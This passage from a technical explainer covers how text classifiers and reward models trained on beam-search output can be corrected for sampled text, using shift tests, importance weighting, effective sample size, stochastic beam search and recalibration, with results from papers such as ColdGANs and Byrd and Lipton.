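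With equal numbers of beam-search and sampled texts, the best possible accuracy is (1 + total variation distance) / 2. An accuracy of 95% means that the distance is at least about 0.9, apart from sampling error. But a large distance is nearly certain for long texts, and it may come from harmless differences such as length. The test can also miss a small difference that matters. If 1% of samples are insulting and beam search returns no insults, a classifier that used only this difference, and used it perfectly, would be 50.5% accurate. The most useful result may be the samples that the second classifier gives the highest probability of being sampled, because they are good candidates for labelling.

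A simpler unlabelled test compares the original classifier's scores on the two sets. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) does this continuously, comparing the most recent scores with a fixed reference set. It measures the largest difference, at any threshold, between the shares of the two sets that score below that threshold. Scores are much easier to compare than whole texts because each score is a single number. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study of shift detection, notes that general-purpose tests lose much of their power on data with many dimensions. But the scores may not change when the classifier fails. For example, a classifier that was trained on no insults and scores everything near zero will still score everything near zero when insults appear.

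### Importance weighting

If the tests reveal a problem, the standard correction is to count some training examples more than others. Under covariate shift, multiplying and dividing by P_train(x) gives

scored error = Σ P_scored(x) · L(x) = Σ P_train(x) · w(x) · L(x), where w(x) = P_scored(x) / P_train(x)

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. In the example with plain and unusual replies, plain replies made up 95% of the training set and 40% of the scored text, so each gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.95 = 0.42. Unusual replies made up 5% of the training set and 60% of the scored text, so each gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.05 = 12. The weighted error on the training set is then 0.95 × 0.42 × 2% + 0.05 × 12 × 30% = 18.8%, which equals the error on the scored text. Training on the weighted loss instead of the ordinary one optimizes the classifier for low error on scored text.

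Reweighting works only if every text that could occur in use could also have occurred in training. Otherwise the formula divides by zero. Ordinary beam search breaks this condition because any text it doesn't return has zero probability. In the two-token example, the B text gets a weight of 0.36, and the weighted error leaves out the other 64% of samples.

Labelling every text in the final beam doesn't solve this, except perhaps for very short answers, because the weights can correct only the relative frequencies of the texts in the beam.

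A team could instead estimate weights from the second classifier. If the two sets are equal in size and that classifier gives a beam-search completion a 90% chance of being a sample, the estimated weight is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. This treats completions that look like samples as stand-ins for samples, which is reasonable for differences in style or length. Weighting still can't correct for an attribute that the beam-search set lacks altogether.

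### How much data is left after weighting?

Even when the condition holds, weights for whole texts can vary enormously. If each token of a text is 1.1 times as likely in use as in training, a 100-token text has a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. The effective sample size is a measure of how much data remains after weighting:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of examples when all the weights are equal. If one text in a set of 1,000 has a weight of 13,800 and the others have a weight of 1, it is 1.15, so the result depends almost entirely on one label. For 1,000 replies in the plain and unusual example, it is about 136.

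The effective size shrinks further as texts get longer. If the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the total is roughly normal, the effective size is the original size multiplied by e^(−0.01n), where n is the number of tokens. A set of 1,000 texts then has an effective size of about 370 if each text is 100 tokens long, and about seven if each is 500.

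Effective sample size is calculated only from the texts in the training set, so a high value doesn't show that weighting is safe. If all the texts in a beam-search set had equal weights, its effective size would equal its full size, no matter how much of the text that sampling can produce was missing from it.

### How ColdGANs keeps the weights finite

In *ColdGANs*, Scialom and colleagues trained a text generator using samples drawn from it at a low temperature, which produces text near the generator's mode without beam search. Any temperature above zero leaves every token with some probability, so every text remains possible.

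They also wanted to use nucleus sampling, which does rule out some texts. Their solution was to draw each text from a mixture:

P_mix(x) = ε · P_nucleus(x) + (1 − ε) · P_cold(x)

In the paper's best setting for summaries, 90% of texts came from nucleus sampling and 10% from sampling at temperature 0.2. The low-temperature part keeps every text's probability under the mixture above zero. Each text's weight was its probability under plain sampling divided by its probability under the mixture. The method capped weights at 5 and, to keep the estimate unbiased, added a correction term that uses a text drawn by plain sampling. The paper reports that the cap rarely applied.

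This kept summary quality from falling. BLEU-4, a version of BLEU that counts sequences of up to four words, was 15.94 before this training, 13.23 after training with plain samples, and 16.86 after training with the mixture. Removing the cap lowered the mixture's score only slightly, to 16.72.

These results don't show that weighting repairs a classifier, because Scialom and colleagues used the weights to multiply the gradient that updated the generator. For the discriminator, they relied on matched data instead of weighting the loss.

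Rare texts may also be missing from a sample even when every text remains possible. In the two-token example, C has a probability of 0.1 as the first token, but at T = 0.2 this falls to about 0.00024. A set of 1,000 samples drawn at that temperature has a 79% chance of containing no text that starts with C. If one does appear, its first token alone contributes a factor of about 415 to its weight.

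Mixing plain samples into a beam-search set keeps the weights small, but exact weighting then in effect discards the beam-search half and trains on the samples. If half of the training texts are plain samples and the system in use also samples plainly, no weight can be higher than 2, and a sampled text that beam search wouldn't return has a weight of exactly 2. A beam-search paragraph with a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰ under plain sampling has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁰.

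### Stochastic beam search

For a new data set, a randomised beam search can return a set of different texts that still supports weighted estimates. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) describes one such method, stochastic beam search, which adds random noise to the log-probability of every complete text and returns the k texts with the highest noisy scores. Because the noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, these texts are a sample without replacement. The first is an ordinary random draw, the second is a draw from the remaining texts, and so on.

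The method doesn't have to list every text. A partial text's noisy score is the highest noisy score among its completions, and the distribution of that maximum depends only on the partial text's probability. The search can therefore draw a partial text's score first, then draw scores for its extensions so that the highest of them equals that score. At each step it keeps the k highest-scoring partial texts, much as ordinary beam search does.

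To estimate an average over ordinary samples, such as a classifier's error rate, each returned text gets the weight

p / (1 − exp(−p / e^κ))

where p is the text's probability and κ is the noisy score of the best text that just missed the cut. A very likely text has a weight close to its own probability. Rare texts all have weights close to e^κ, so they count about equally. Kool and colleagues prove that the weighted sum is unbiased, but recommend dividing it by the total weight, which adds a small bias and makes the estimate much more stable. The search must not use length adjustment or early stopping, because either would change the probabilities that the weights rely on.

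In tests on three sentences, stochastic beam search estimated average translation quality more precisely than ordinary sampling at temperatures below 0.5, but not at 0.5. The benefit comes from avoiding duplicates, which are rare in long samples at higher temperatures. The method is therefore most useful for short or very predictable outputs. It can't correct an existing beam-search set, because the original search added no noise.

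### Recalibrating the scores

Adjusting the scores takes less work than retraining. Suppose the attribute's rate was 5% in the training set and is 20% among samples, and the text within each class hasn't changed. The rule behind the earlier refusal example then corrects each score:

new odds = old odds × (new rate odds / old rate odds)

A score of 0.30 has odds of 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. When the rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20, its odds rise from 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053 to 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, a factor of 4.75. Multiplying the score's odds by 4.75 gives 2.04, so the corrected score is 2.04 / 3.04 = 0.67.

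This is the prior shift mentioned earlier, which *MAGDiff* (2023), a paper on detecting shifts, calls label shift. Changing the decoder often changes the wording as well as the rate, and the correction can then do harm. A score of 0.30 at a 5% rate means that the evidence is about 8.1 times as common in texts with the attribute as in others, which could be true of a stock phrase in beam-search text. If samples vary the wording and the phrase is only twice as common in texts with the attribute, the correct score is 0.33, so adjusting the score to 0.67 is much worse than leaving it at 0.30.

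Estimating the new rate without labels relies on the same assumption. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) shows that, under label shift, the rate has changed if and only if the distribution of the classifier's predictions has changed. For a classifier that catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives, the estimate is

estimated rate = (share flagged − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05)

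When the true rate is 20%, the classifier flags 20% of outputs, and the estimated rate is correct. But if the classifier catches only 40% of the positives in sampled text, it flags 12% of outputs, and the estimated rate falls to 9%.

With a few hundred labelled samples, a team can avoid the assumption by fitting a new curve from scores to probabilities. If the curve always rises with the score, the ranking of outputs stays the same. The new curve can then correct a filter's threshold, but it can't improve best-of-n, because the same output still ranks first.

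### Do weights affect large neural classifiers?

A small classifier can't fit every training example, so weighting the examples influences which ones it gets wrong. A large one may fit them all, which leaves no training errors for the weights to influence. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. When they trained networks to tell cats from dogs, the weights had a clear effect early on, but most of it disappeared with further training.

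They found the same when they trained BERT to recognise paraphrases. But with the more extreme weights, the effect took over 100 passes through the data to fade, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four. Penalising large parameters partly restored the effect of the weights, while dropout, another common way to limit overfitting, did not. Discarding examples from one class had a lasting effect.

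*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains why the effect of the weights fades for linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, training with the usual loss approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Giving an example a weight of 3 is like including it three times, which doesn't change its position, so the weights affect how quickly training approaches the final boundary but not where that boundary is. If the classes overlap, the weights do affect the final boundary.

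A different loss can make the weights matter again. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to the shape of the usual loss, which falls exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident in a correct answer. With a loss that falls more slowly, the final boundary depended on the weights, and accuracy on image tasks was up to 9 points higher than with the usual loss and the same kind of weighting. Stopping training early helped with both losses. However, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that a broad family of reweighting methods produces large models close to those from ordinary training, and that a small penalty on the parameters doesn't help.

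Weights therefore probably still have some effect on a classifier fine-tuned for a few passes. None of these studies varied the decoding method. Byrd and Lipton also weighted whole classes, so their results provide little evidence about the extreme weights that individual texts can have.

The closest test on reward models is in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025). During reinforcement learning, they repeatedly retrained the reward model on its original preference pairs, giving more weight to replies that the language model had come to favour. The original replies were sampled, so every reply had a nonzero probability and the weights were finite. With a one-billion-parameter summarisation model, the win rate against reference summaries averaged 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for standard training.

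It's unclear how much of this gain came from the weights. The weight of a pair is the product of the two replies' ratios, so two 100-token replies with a ratio of 1.1 per token would have a weight of about 190 million. To limit such large weights, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns 190 million into 1.02. They also penalised the language model for moving away from its most recent version instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, this second change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The comparison didn't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so some of the remaining gain could have come from retraining rather than the weights.

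### When to label sampled text instead

Labelling fresh samples is the better choice when the scored outputs are long or the beam-search set has few or no examples of the attribute, because weighting can't fix either problem. It is also better when the classifier ranks samples poorly, which recalibration can't fix. Ackermann and colleagues chose weighting because new human comparisons are slow and expensive, but their original data came from sampling. A team with ordinary beam-search data can't use weighting for long replies.

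Even where weighting is valid, it may take fewer fresh labels than expected to match the weighted set. In the plain-and-unusual example, 1,000 weighted labels are about as informative as 136 labels on matched samples, which need no weights.

Recalibration is enough when the classifier ranks samples well and only its threshold is wrong. New machine text for a discriminator needs no labelling, so there is little reason to attempt any correction instead of generating new text.
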